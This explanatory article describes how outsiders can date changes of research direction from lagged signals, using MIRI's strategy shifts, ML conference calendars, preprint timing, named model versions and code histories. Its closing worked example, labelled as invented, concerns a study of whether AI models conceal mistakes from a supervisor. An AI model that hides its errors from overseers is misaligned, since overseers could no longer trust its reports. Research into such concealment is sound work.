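# Lags between research decisions and observable signals in publications, hiring and grants

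## What is being dated: decisions, work and visible signals

Research groups and their funders usually change direction before outsiders can see it. A laboratory that drops a method keeps publishing about it for months, because the papers describe work already done. A funder that loses interest in a topic still has grants running on it. Papers, grant entries, job advertisements and team pages are signals, meaning public traces of research activity. The time between a decision and the signal it produces is a lag. To date a decision, an outside observer has to work backwards from the signal, allowing for the lag.

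The need tends to arise after a negative result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which AI researchers had put a great deal of effort into. A sparse autoencoder breaks a neural network's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that people can interpret them. Simple classifiers trained on those features did worse, on average across datasets, than ordinary logistic regression. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) then built artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tried recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, while accounting for about 71 percent of the variation in the data.

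Suppose someone with no inside contacts wants to know which teams left sparse autoencoders because of results like these, and when. The publication dates of the negative papers do not establish even when each team first had the evidence. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two of the 2025 paper's five authors, were on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, so that team had the evidence before the public did.

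Work of this kind is part of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. The field publishes fast and often informally. Many results first appear as preprints, papers made public before or without formal publication, usually on arXiv, a free online archive that dates every version. Many machine learning conferences run submissions and peer review through OpenReview, a website that makes much of that record public. Researchers also post findings and changes of plan on blogs and forums. One piece of work can therefore leave several dated traces. For example, the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues went up on arXiv and later appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

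### From evidence to public record

Several steps separate a negative result from a visible change of course, and each takes time for its own reasons. The people concerned see the evidence, come to believe it, and decide to change what they work on or fund. New projects then start and old ones end. Finally, someone writes up the results, and an entry appears in an archive or database.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, has documented the early links unusually well. In 2017 it took up new research directions, largely a search for foundations for AI that would not rest on present-day machine learning. In December 2019 it still reported steady progress, but also disappointment with the concrete results. A year later, its executive director Nate Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely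 failed", meaning that he and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there.

Moving from evidence to belief thus took about a year after the first stated disappointment, and some three years after the work began. Soares's account suggests this was because he could not tell whether the theory was flawed, the domain too hard or the execution poor. While poor execution remains a possible explanation, it makes sense to try again. A single result seldom settles such a question. For instance, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind called their negative results on sparse autoencoders "not enough to pivot on their own".

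The next delay, from belief to decision, comes from weighing alternatives and getting people to agree. MIRI decided to drop its old line of research before it had a replacement. It spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, then shifted its strategy towards policy and public communication in 2023. The two decisions were more than two years apart, so an observer who waits for the new programme to appear will date the end of the old one more than two years late.

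After a decision to change research direction, the old and new work follow separate timelines. Some MIRI staff left, others tried to rescue the 2017 research, and others moved to different experiments. The institute continued to support the 2017 programmes on a smaller scale through 2021 and 2022. Such work is carry-over, meaning work in the old direction that continues after the decision to leave it. Work in the new direction begins at the project start, which may depend on hiring. Experiments and writing then take months, followed by further delays from peer review, conference timetables and database maintainers' routines.

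Milton Friedman's *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948) divided the delay in a government's response to a disturbance into three lags: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. In research, the recognition lag runs from evidence to belief. The action lag runs from belief to the decision and the first commitment of people or money, and the effect lag runs from that commitment to the published record.

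Friedman added that governments cannot change their spending quickly, since projects take time to start efficiently and stopping them abruptly is wasteful. A laboratory halfway through an experiment has the same reason to finish it. He also suspected, while calling much of the analysis conjectural, that policies with a long action lag tend to have a short effect lag. For example, public spending is slow to change but affects employment almost at once, while a central bank can act promptly and then wait a long time for results. If something similar holds in research, a group that decides quickly will not necessarily change its publications quickly.

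The comparison is limited because a new tax law or a change in interest rates is a dated public act, whereas a research group can decide in a private meeting. Outsiders mostly see the end of the effect lag, when the results of the decision appear.

### Four dates

A change of course can be dated in at least four ways. Private resolution is when the people in charge make up their minds, and this is the decision date proper. Commitment is when they move people or money. The public announcement may come later, or never. The measurable change in effort is when a count of staff, spending or output shifts. MIRI changed course twice, and its posts allow at least a rough estimate of each date.

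| | Leaving the 2017 research | Turning to policy and communications |
|---|---|---|
| Private resolution | 2020, probably after March | During 2023 |
| Commitment of people or money | Staff leaving or changing projects by December 2020 | Outreach work expanding by the end of 2023 |
| Public announcement | 21 December 2020 | 4 January 2024 |
| Measurable change in effort | Annual spending highest in 2020, lowest in 2022 | New teams still forming in December 2024 |

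MIRI's spending figures show how far apart the dates can be. According to its end-of-year update for 2024, MIRI's annual expenses between 2019 and 2023 ranged from $5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020, the year its leaders lost faith in its research. Much of the unplanned spending in 2020 went to relocating staff because of the pandemic, so the accounts alone would give a misleading picture of MIRI's commitment to that research.

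MIRI's papers would also have misled an observer. MIRI did not disclose most of its research by default, and it warned that its public work was unrepresentative. In 2020 that public work included two new theoretical frameworks, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, so the publication list looked healthy. MIRI later reported that the team for agent foundations, its older programme on the theory of agency, stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022. An observer who mistook that programme for the abandoned one would have found no change in team size from which to date the decision.

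By contrast, the first visible effect of MIRI's turn to policy was a drop in visible activity. MIRI announced the shift in its January 2024 strategy update, which dated it to 2023, and in December 2024 it still described several new teams as in the making. In a 2024 forum discussion, a member of MIRI's communications staff said that the work of making the shift was a large part of why the year had looked quieter from outside than 2023.

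Measures of a whole field's effort are even coarser. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of research agendas, estimates how many full-time staff work on each one. It estimates 30 to 60 people for "pragmatic interpretability", which applies simple tools for studying a model's internals to concrete safety problems. A team of ten could join or leave without taking the total outside that range.

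The four dates need not follow the order in the table. *Fiscal Foresight and Information Flows* (Leeper, Walker and Yang, 2009) collects cases in which people reacted to a tax change before it took effect. A US law enacted in October 1986 raised the top rate on capital gains from 20 to 28 percent, starting in 1987. Investors sold early, and the gains they realised rose from $172 billion in 1985 to $328 billion in 1986. In another case, business investment began to rise after the House of Representatives passed a bill in October 2001, five months before the president signed it. An analyst who dates the change from the signature puts the effect before the cause, because the people making the choices knew more than the analyst did. Similarly, researchers who sense that a line of work is losing support can begin something else before their managers decide anything, in which case the change in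 effort comes before the decision.

Some decisions can't be dated to a single day. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a pivot in its approach made "over the past year". The decision date for a change like that is a period, and a more exact answer would be false. It helps to define where the period starts and ends. The start might be the first time members of the group seriously questioned the old line of work, and the end might be the last time they started a substantial new project on it.

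### Lags, leads and bounds

A lag distribution, meaning the share of cases with a lag of one month, two months and so on, is more useful than a single typical lag. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* (2025) contains a small one. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) is an American organisation with a committee that dates the peaks and troughs of the US economy, a task much like dating a turn in research from outside. The committee announced the six peaks since 1980 after 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 12 months, a mean of a little over 7. It announced the six troughs after 8, 12, 15, 15, 20 and 21 months, a mean of about 15. The same committee, using the same kinds of data, took about twice as long to recognise a recovery as a downturn, so a lag measured on groups entering a research area may be a poor guide to groups leaving it.

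The committee waits partly so that statistical agencies can revise their figures. Waiting also makes sense for research records, which may be incomplete at first. A count of last quarter's grants will be low if funders have not yet entered all of them, and the resulting dip at the end of the series is easy to mistake for a decline in the field.

Leading signals move before a stated reference event and lagging signals move after it. The event has to be stated because the same series can lead one event and lag another. US unemployment reached its low in May 2007, seven months before economic activity peaked that December. When activity reached its low in June 2009, unemployment kept rising until October. For research, the natural reference event is the change in what people work on. An advertisement for a researcher in a new area would lead that change if the employer needs the recruit before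 the work can begin, while a conference paper from the new project lags it.

Setting bounds on an event's date takes less evidence than estimating a lag. An earliest bound is the first date the event could have happened, and a latest bound is the last. If a group posts a paper in June, that date is a latest bound on the start of the project behind it, even if nobody knows how long the project took.

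### Working back to a range

The observer first chooses which date to estimate, because evidence that dates an announcement to the day may leave the date of the private decision uncertain by a year. The observer then collects dated traces and allows for the lag of each. If groups of a certain kind take six to nine months from project start to preprint, a June preprint suggests that the project started between the previous September and December, and that the decision came no later than that start. When there are many signals and the lag distribution is known, back-calculation does this statistically, estimating when the causes occurred from the dates of their delayed effects. Finally, the observer combines the results and reports a range.

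A simple case is dating MIRI's private decision to move away from its 2017 research. In its December 2019 fundraising post, MIRI said that it had doubled its alignment research team in two years, and it asked donors for $1 million to keep growing in 2020. The decision therefore came after that post, provided that MIRI was not raising money for a programme its leaders had already given up. It came no later than 21 December 2020, when MIRI announced the change. Spending is weak evidence of the date because relocation costs distorted it.

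In the announcement, MIRI said it had moved most of its operations to rural areas in March 2020. It credited the new arrangements with quicker feedback and more changes of direction, the biggest of which was the turn away from the 2017 research. MIRI therefore probably decided on that turn between March and December 2020. Soares and his colleagues may know the month, but outsiders can't reliably identify it from their posts.

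## Tracing papers back through conference and journal calendars

Most machine-learning groups leave a fuller record of papers than MIRI did, and conference schedules determine when many of those papers appear. The largest conferences have one submission deadline a year and announce their decisions together months later. An observer who knows the calendar can work back from a published paper to a date by which its authors had written it.

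### One cycle, and the path after a rejection

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is among the largest in the field. For its 2026 meeting, abstracts were due on 4 May and full papers on 6 May. Authors received reviews on 22 July, 77 days after the paper deadline, and discussed them with the reviewers until early August. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set 24 September for decisions, 141 days after the paper deadline. The camera-ready version of accepted main-track papers, which is the final text for publication, was due on 6 November, 184 days after the paper deadline. The first event, an expo day in Sydney, falls on 6 December, 214 days after it, and the main conference opens there two days later.

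A paper presented at NeurIPS in December 2026 was a complete draft by 6 May. The project had started by then, and most of its results existed. Any single experiment may be more recent, because authors can add results in revision, but the AI models tested in a paper often help to date its experiments.

A paper rejected by NeurIPS takes longer to appear. The next large conference is the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), whose call for papers set 18 September 2026 for abstracts, 25 September for full papers and 16 December for decisions. NeurIPS announced its decisions on 24 September, so authors had one day to submit a rejected paper to ICLR. They also had to register an abstract six days before they knew the NeurIPS result. ICLR's author guidelines forbid placeholder abstracts and papers under review elsewhere, so this was possible only if the organisers didn't count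 an abstract alone as a parallel submission. Authors with poor reviews in July could also withdraw from NeurIPS early.

The same guidelines list different dates, with papers due on 16 September and decisions on 9 December, but ICLR's home page matches the call for papers. A 16 September deadline would have come before the NeurIPS decisions and ruled out the quick route. An observer reconstructing an old cycle should check its dates on more than one page.

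The other main option is ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, which meets in Rio de Janeiro from 31 July 2027. The table tracks a paper first submitted to NeurIPS on 6 May 2026.

| Conference that accepts it | Paper due | Decision | Days from 6 May 2026 to decision | Days from 6 May 2026 to first conference day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 141 | 214 |
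| ICLR 2027 | 25 September 2026 | 16 December 2026 | 224 | No date in the call for papers |
| ICML 2027 | 22 January 2027 | 3 May 2027 | 362 | 451 |

Submitting to ICLR first doesn't delay a later submission to ICML, because the ICML deadline is 37 days after ICLR's decisions. A paper presented in Rio may be new work from January 2027, or it may have been written by May 2026 and be on its third submission. The proceedings don't show which, and the two dates are 261 days apart.

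Most submissions are rejected. ICLR accepted about 39 percent of the 2017 to 2025 submissions analysed in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025), which excludes withdrawn papers. Acceptance also depends heavily on chance. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which a second set of reviewers would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Two groups that change direction in the same week and work at the same speed can reach the proceedings eight months apart because they had different reviewers.

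### How deadlines bunch the output

The time from starting a project to having a paper accepted consists of the work itself, the wait for the next deadline, and the review. The wait for the deadline depends on when in the year the group started.

Suppose a group decides on 7 April 2026 to take up a new topic, begins at once and needs five months to produce a paper. It finishes in early September, submits to ICLR and can be accepted on 16 December. A second group does the same on 7 May. It finishes in early October, misses the ICLR deadline and submits to ICML, which announces acceptances on 3 May 2027. The one-month gap between the groups' decisions to start becomes a gap of four and a half months between their acceptances.

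The delay is longest for a group that submits to only one conference. If the second group sends its work only to NeurIPS, and NeurIPS keeps a similar calendar, its first paper on the new topic is due in May 2027 and appears that December, 19 months after the decision. Any paper on its old topic that it submitted on 6 May 2026 appears in December 2026, so an outsider reading those proceedings would see the group publishing on a topic it left seven months earlier.

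If papers become ready at random times through the year, a group with one annual deadline waits six months on average. A group willing to submit to any of the three conferences has gaps of 142, 119 and 104 days between deadlines, taking 6 May as the NeurIPS date in both years. More papers become ready during the longer gaps, so the average wait is (142² + 119² + 104²) / (2 × 365), or about 62 days. In practice, researchers plan their work around deadlines, which shortens the wait but bunches papers even more.

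Su and colleagues tracked citations to 1,527 papers submitted to ICML 2023, from July 2023 to November 2024. Citations peaked in four two-month periods, beginning in September 2023 and in January, May and September 2024. Each period coincided with the submission deadline of ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, and periods with more submissions also had more citations. Since citations come from newly released papers, a burst of citations suggests a burst of new papers. A monthly count of papers on a topic will rise and fall in the same way, so it needs seasonal correction before it can be used as evidence of a change in research direction.

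NeurIPS notes that *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* accept papers on a rolling schedule. A group can therefore submit its first paper on a new topic to either journal as soon as the paper is ready, without waiting for a conference deadline.

### When preprints shorten the delay

A preprint lets an outsider see a paper before it formally appears. For a paper at NeurIPS 2026, that is 214 days earlier if the authors post the preprint on the day of the deadline, 73 days earlier if they wait for the decision, and 30 days earlier if they wait until the camera-ready version is due.

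*Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (Feldman, Lo and Ammar, 2018) lists reasons for posting a preprint early and for waiting. Some authors wait because they want to stay anonymous to reviewers or fear spreading a mistaken result. Others post early to get comments or to claim a finding before a rival does. Conference rules often leave the choice to authors, and ICLR expressly allows posting on arXiv during review. An observer therefore needs to estimate the lag for each group separately, by comparing the arXiv dates of the group's past papers with the deadlines of the conferences that accepted them.

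Su and colleagues report that over 25 percent of ICML 2023 submissions were on arXiv before the paper deadline, and over 50 percent before authors received their reviews. They do not state the denominator. ICML received 6,538 submissions that year, but the percentages accompany a comparison of arXiv dates for papers whose authors had ranked them in a survey, so the denominator is probably the ranked papers that had an arXiv date. If so, the calculation leaves out papers that never went on arXiv, and the shares of all submissions would be lower.

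In the same comparison, authors posted their highest-ranked papers on 4 March 2023 on average, and their lowest-ranked on 8 March. The survey went out on 26 January, immediately after the deadline, and the conference opened on 23 July. The typical preprint thus appeared five or six weeks after the deadline and about four and a half months before the conference. Low-ranked papers were more likely to appear very early or very late. Su and colleagues suggest that other conferences had already rejected many of the early ones. A preprint posted long before a deadline may therefore be older work that has been resubmitted, and its posting date is still a better guide to when the work was done than the conference's dates.

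Older studies found less early posting. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?*, matched 5,527 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2020 with arXiv by title. They report that 1,083 of them, or 19.59 percent, were on arXiv before the conference announced its decisions, but their description of the data gives 948, or about 17 percent. By year, the lower count works out to 31 percent of submissions in 2017, 8 percent in 2018, 20 percent in 2019 and 16 percent in 2020. A 2017 study of leading computer science conferences, cited by Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) in *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, found 23 percent of their papers on arXiv. Authors had posted 56 percent of those before or during review, which is about 13 percent of all the papers.

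These figures are out of date. Jung and colleagues matched 14,012 of 28,086 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 with arXiv papers, or about half. In Wang and colleagues' 2017–2020 data, the share was 21 percent, counting posts made at any time. The two studies matched titles differently, and Jung and colleagues left out withdrawn papers, so part of the increase may come from method. But the share more than doubled, and most of the later sample dates from after 2020. An observer who applied the 2017–2020 rate to a recent paper would probably overestimate how long it took to become public.

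At most about half of submissions were posted as preprints before the decision, because Jung and colleagues counted preprints posted at any time. Many submissions have no preprint at all. Looking only at accepted papers understates how many, because submissions with early preprints are accepted more often. In Wang and colleagues' sample, ICLR accepted 49 percent of the submissions posted before decisions and 33 percent of the rest.

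### Workshops and forum posts

Workshops, smaller meetings held alongside a conference, have a shorter schedule. NeurIPS suggested 29 August 2026 as the submission date for workshop papers and required organisers to decide on them by 29 September. The workshops run from 11 to 13 December. A group could therefore start a project after the main deadline in May, write up early results by late August and present them in the same week as main-conference papers finished nearly four months earlier. A workshop paper may be the first sign that a group has changed direction.

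The same work often appears more than once. ICLR, for example, allows the submission of papers already presented at workshops without published proceedings. An observer counting papers should count the two versions as one project and date it from the workshop.

Some alignment researchers report results and changes of plan in forum posts, which can appear sooner still because they don't have to go through review or wait for a deadline. But a university group whose students need conference papers to find jobs has less reason to write for a forum, and some organisations publish little, as MIRI did when it kept most of its research private. A lack of posts is therefore informative only for groups that normally post.

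### Journals take longer and vary more

Evidence from other sciences usually comes from journals. For *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals*, Björk and Solomon (2013) sampled 20 papers from each of 135 journals, working backwards from the last paper of 2012. Papers took an average of 12.2 months from submission to publication, with 6.4 months before acceptance and 5.8 after. The NeurIPS cycle is shorter, at 214 days, or about seven months.

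| Field | Submission to acceptance (months) | Acceptance to publication (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 4.7 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| Engineering | 5.0 | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Biomedicine | 4.7 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 5.1 | 13.3 |
| Business and economics | 10.8 | 7.0 | 17.7 |

Conference papers in the same cycle all wait the same time for a decision, but journal papers do not. The standard deviation of the total journal delay was 7.2 months, more than half the mean. Differences between papers in the same journal accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the time to acceptance, partly because authors take very different amounts of time over revisions. Differences between journals accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the time from acceptance to publication, so an observer can estimate a journal's publishing delay from its other papers. A journal's average review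 time is a much weaker guide to the review time of any one paper.

The averages are a poor guide to current delays. They describe papers from 2012 and earlier, and Björk and Solomon expected delays to shrink as more journals published online without waiting to fill an issue. The seven journals in their sample that had been open access from the start took only 6.0 months in total. The study also dated publication by the journal issue, even when a version had gone online earlier, but it counted time only from submission to the journal that finally published the paper, so it missed time lost to rejections elsewhere. Many journals print submission and acceptance dates on each paper, and the observer should use those where available.

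### Choosing a date

A conference paper can have at least four dates: the first arXiv version, the submission on OpenReview, the acceptance and the publication of the proceedings. The best date for tracing a decision is that of the earliest version containing the work in question, usually the earlier of the first arXiv version and the first OpenReview submission. The project must have started by both dates, so the earlier one gives a tighter limit on when it began. Acceptance and proceedings dates are a last resort because they depend on timetables that the research group does not control. If only the conference is known, its paper deadline can stand in for the submission date.

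A paper's earliest version may have a different title. Lin and colleagues estimate that, of nearly 142,000 computer science preprints from 2008 to 2017, 77 percent were later formally published, including 11 percent under a changed title. Searching by exact title would therefore miss the preprint for roughly one in seven of these published papers. Authors also revise preprints, so the observer should check that the first version already contains the relevant result.

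OpenReview is especially useful for ICLR, which keeps rejected and withdrawn submissions public. Someone tracing an ICML 2027 paper may find that ICLR rejected an earlier version, and can date the work from that submission. But ICLR generally names authors only after decisions, so for ICLR 2027 an outsider must wait 82 days from the paper deadline to learn which group submitted each paper. The exception is withdrawn papers, whose authors are named immediately. NeurIPS is harder to search this way. Jung and colleagues chose to study ICLR partly because many OpenReview records for other conferences, including NeurIPS, lacked final decisions or the summaries that explain them.

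Counting papers over time requires the same kind of date for every paper. If researchers in a field start posting preprints earlier, a series based on first appearance will show the field moving sooner even though nobody has changed what they work on. The submission deadline of the conference that accepted the paper is steadier, though it dates resubmitted papers too late.

The choice of date can also move a paper from one year to another. Suppose its authors post it on arXiv on 6 May 2026, NeurIPS rejects it, and ICML accepts it the following May. It is then a 2026 paper by its arXiv date but a 2027 paper by the date of its ICML submission, acceptance or proceedings. A similar problem affects the 88 journal-track papers in the NeurIPS 2026 programme. Journals had already accepted them, so the conference's May deadline is unrelated to when their authors wrote them.

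Acceptance dates can distort a time series. Papers for ICLR 2026 were due in September 2025, and the conference announced its decisions in January 2026. Papers for ICLR 2027 were due in September 2026, but the decisions come that December. Counting ICLR papers by year of acceptance therefore puts two conferences in 2026 and, if ICLR keeps the December date, only one in 2027. A topic with a constant share of the programme would seem to surge in 2026 and then fall back.

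## Using the contents of a paper to date its experiments

Even a paper's earliest version gives only the latest possible date for its experiments. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) describes 40 AI model evaluations chosen by hand for variety. In one, a journal article, Cheung and Zhang put questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o on 25 October 2024. They later revised the article without running the model again, and it came out in February 2026, more than 15 months after the experiment.

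Evidence in a paper, or in the code and plans published with it, can often narrow the range of possible dates for its experiments. The table lists the main kinds of evidence, strongest first.

| Evidence | Earliest bound on the experiments | Latest bound on the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Stated test dates | Yes | Yes |
| Named model versions | Yes, the model's release | Rarely |
| Code-repository history | Rarely | Yes, for results already in the repository |
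| Preregistration | Yes, if filed before the tests | No |
| Dataset versions | Yes, the version's release | No |
| Internships and fellowships | No, only a likely period | No |

### Stated test dates

The best evidence of when experiments were run is a date stated in the paper, but most papers don't give one. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched the full text of 4,757 papers that evaluate large language models and found a test date in 877 of them, or 18.4 percent. The share was 28 percent in medicine and 5 percent in coding. Alignment papers are probably more like coding papers in this respect, so an observer usually won't have a test date to use.

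A date stated in a paper may cover only some of its experiments. Xiao and Wang, whose study of social decisions is in Iacono's set, tested one ChatGPT model from May to November 2023 and another from April to August 2024. They then ran a check on GPT-4o over three days in July 2025, and the article appeared that September. An observer who noted only the July date would miss that the experiments began more than two years earlier.

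Some models' prompt templates, the standard text that software wraps around each request, insert the current date, so a saved prompt would show when the test ran. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examines 16 papers that used such models. Thirteen had released code that builds prompts from the official template, but none of those thirteen had released logs of the prompts.

The inserted date can also be wrong. The template for Meta's Llama 3.1 inserts 26 July 2024 unless the software supplies another date. Code from three of the 16 papers could insert a fixed date that the papers don't mention.

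### Named model versions

The date a developer releases a model is normally the earliest date outsiders could have run an experiment on it. Other experiments in the same paper, such as tests of older models, may have come earlier.

New models appear often enough that the models tested in a paper can help date its experiments. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tracks a chosen set of models released between August 2025 and May 2026. From a random day in that period, the median wait for the next release was 10.3 days. If a group always tests the newest model, the release dates place its work to within a few weeks.

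Vague model names make the earliest possible date of an experiment less precise. Only seven of Iacono's 40 records identified an exact snapshot, meaning a fixed build of a model. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, but one of its snapshots dates from 6 August. If a paper specifies only "GPT-4o", the earliest safe date for its experiments with that model is May.

If a newer model is missing from a paper, the experiments could still have been run after its release, because the authors may have had no interest in it or no budget for it. A model that the paper did use sets a latest possible date for the experiments only if the developer has withdrawn it and nobody outside the developer can still run it.

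A paper's experiments may predate the release of the model they used, because staff at a developer such as Google DeepMind, and outside testers with the developer's permission, may have early access. An observer should check the authors' employers and the paper's acknowledgements before treating the release date as the earliest possible date for the experiments.

More often, the bound is correct but applies to a late addition. Kliem and colleagues tested ChatGPT's advice on treating prolonged epileptic seizures in 2023 and 2024, then added GPT-4o and GPT-5 in August 2025. Their article appeared on 28 August, 21 days after GPT-5's release. Dating the whole project by GPT-5 would put its start at most three weeks before publication, although testing began in 2023.

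Additions like this also turn up in publication records. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, found 556 journal articles with a recorded date of receipt. In 11 of them, the newest model in the article came out after that date. The authors had presumably added it during revision, although some of the recorded dates may be wrong. Preprints can also gain newer models when they are revised. DevBench, a test of coding ability, went online in January 2026, and its third version, posted in May, included a model that was about 22 days old.

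Old models can mislead in the opposite direction. Three of the preprints in Iacono's set went online on 15 July 2026, and the newest model in each was between 455 and 722 days old. The experiments may have been old, or the authors may have run them that month on models they already knew. Some authors choose old models on purpose, as Feng and colleagues partly did when comparing AI judges of differing ability. Interpretability researchers also need access to a model's internals, and they save effort by using a model for which someone has already trained sparse autoencoders. An old model in an interpretability paper is therefore weak evidence of an old project.

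### Code history

Many authors publish their code in a repository, usually with Git, which stores each change as a dated entry called a commit. If a commit contains results, the experiment that produced them ran no later than the date of that commit. Similarly, the project started no later than the date of the first commit. A commit that adds the code for an experiment is poor evidence that the experiment ran after that date, because the authors may have run it before they saved the code.

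Most public commit histories are of little help in dating experiments. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) searched for the repositories of about 15,000 NeurIPS papers from 2022 to 2025 and matched about 5,000. Only 677 of these, or 13 percent, showed the research developing before the paper went on arXiv. More than half had fewer than five commits, either in total or before the arXiv date. In another quarter, the first commit came less than 30 days before the paper. One likely reason is that teams work in private and copy the finished code into a public repository shortly before publication. In those cases, the first public commit is weak evidence of when the work began.

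Commit dates can also be unreliable, because Git normally takes them from the author's computer and authors can change them. *An open framework for archival, reproducible, and transparent science* (2025) describes a way to have each commit timestamped independently so that others can validate the history. The date of the last commit is a poor estimate of when the last experiment took place, since that commit may only fix a typo. Even in the repositories with fuller histories, Gong and colleagues classed 57 percent of commits as irrelevant to research decisions.

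A good repository history can show changes of direction that the paper leaves out. Gong and colleagues used a language model to extract 13,271 research decisions from 599 repositories. They classed 11.5 percent as abandoned, meaning that the repository's authors had removed the work without a clear successor. A dated record of abandoned work may be more informative than the published result for someone tracing why a group left a method.

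### Preregistrations, datasets and acknowledgements

A preregistration is a dated public plan for a study. If researchers filed it before testing, the project began no later than the filing date, and the tests in the plan were run after it. The protocol in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* makes this order easier to verify, because researchers file their plan before the next model exists and then run the analysis on that model.

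The filing date can mislead, however. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) registered the study reported in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* after they had finished the analysis, as the registration record states. The date therefore shows only the latest that the analysis could have ended. Researchers also change their plans. Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered one model for reading papers and then switched to another, partly because it was cheaper. The observer should take model names from the paper and use the plan only for its date.

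Dataset versions work like model versions, with the same exceptions for early access and late additions. Researchers use popular datasets for years, so the bound is often too early to help. The relevant date is the version's release date, not the latest date in the data, because a dataset can contain future dates. For example, Gringras and Salahshoor searched a March 2026 copy of OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, and one of the papers they included has a publication date in November 2026. They posted their own revised paper in September.

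Acknowledgements are the weakest evidence of when experiments were run. Junior researchers often note there that they did the work during an internship or fellowship, and the programme's published dates give an approximate period. But a supervisor may have begun the project earlier, and the researcher may have finished it months after leaving.

### How old are the models in published papers?

Three large studies from 2026 measured how far published evaluations trail behind new models. Gabashvili collected 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026 and counted the days between the release of the newest identifiable model in each publication and the publication's first appearance online. The median was 474 days overall, 504.5 for journal articles and 218 for preprints. Among the 545 journal articles with usable dates, the newest model was already a median of 299 days old when the journal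 received the manuscript, and the median time from receipt to publication was 137 days. Most of the delay came before the journal received the paper, but the dates don't show how much of that time went to experiments, writing or earlier rejections.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues searched PubMed, an index of medical literature, for January 2023 to June 2026 and found 11,628 records, in 5,775 of which they could date a model. The median preprint evaluated a model released one quarter before publication, and the median randomised trial evaluated one released seven quarters before. They attribute this difference to the choice of model, not the length of trials. Of the trials that named a model, 62 percent used a discontinued model family, compared with 16 percent of preprints. Among studies of families still receiving releases, trials and preprints had almost the same lag.

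Their method can't establish that explanation, because it hides much of the delay. They dated each family by its newest release at the time of publication. A trial that tested GPT-4 in 2023 and appeared in 2025 would therefore count as using the latest GPT-4 release available in 2025, so slow and fast studies of an active family would look alike. A two-year trial that began with GPT-3.5 while it was current would count as a study of a discontinued family. The comparison among active families also includes only 22 trials.

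Gringras and Salahshoor tried to separate models that were already behind when they were tested from those that became outdated before publication. They scored models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, they compared the best model tested with the best model publicly available on the test date, so the comparison excluded any time that passed after the test.

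Across 12,668 papers, the median gap was 10.45 points, but most of the test dates were guesses. Where authors gave no date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median rose to 14.84 points when they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 with a delay of a year. In the 746 papers with stated test dates and usable scores, the median was 3.52. Many authors therefore tested models that were already behind, but how far behind is uncertain. A typical delay of about a year would fit the similarity between 3.83 and 3.52, though authors who report their dates may also choose newer models.

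### Separating delay from choice

The age of a model at publication has two parts:

age at publication = (test date − release date) + (publication date − test date)

A model's age when a paper is published is the time from the model's release to testing plus the time from testing to publication. The first period depends on when the authors started and which model they chose, while the second is the publication delay. Without a test date, the model's age can't be divided into the two.

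Two articles in Iacono's set report tests that Sheikhalishahi and colleagues ran in September 2025, using the same three models on two sets of Persian medical exams. One article appeared in December and the other the following May. GPT-5, the newest model in both, was 118 days old when the first was published and 274 days old when the second was. Subtracting a typical model age from each publication date would therefore give test dates 156 days apart for work done in the same month.

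Medical figures are especially unsafe to apply to alignment research. About 77 percent of the publications Gabashvili examined concern health, and 88 percent are journal articles. Clinical trials need approval and patients, whereas many alignment experiments need only a model and computing time. Alignment researchers also rely more on preprints, and the medical studies include few of these. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a named model in the title or abstract of only 36 percent of preprints. An alignment group's own earlier papers are a better guide, if they state test dates.

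### A worked example

Suppose a small group posts a preprint on 20 August 2026 about whether AI models conceal mistakes from a supervisor. The paper is invented, but the model releases are real. The main experiment compares GPT-5.5 with three older models, and an appendix repeats it on GPT-5.6. The authors state no test dates, have no ties to OpenAI and thank nobody for early access. Their repository has regular commits from the start and appears to be the one they worked in.

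| Date in 2026 | Trace | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March | First commit, with trial code for an older model | The project had started |
| 24 April | OpenAI opens GPT-5.5 to outside developers | Tests of GPT-5.5 came on or after this date |
| 18 June | Commit with the main results | The main experiment was over |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 | The appendix tests came on or after this date |
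| 22 July | Commit with the appendix results | The appendix tests were over |
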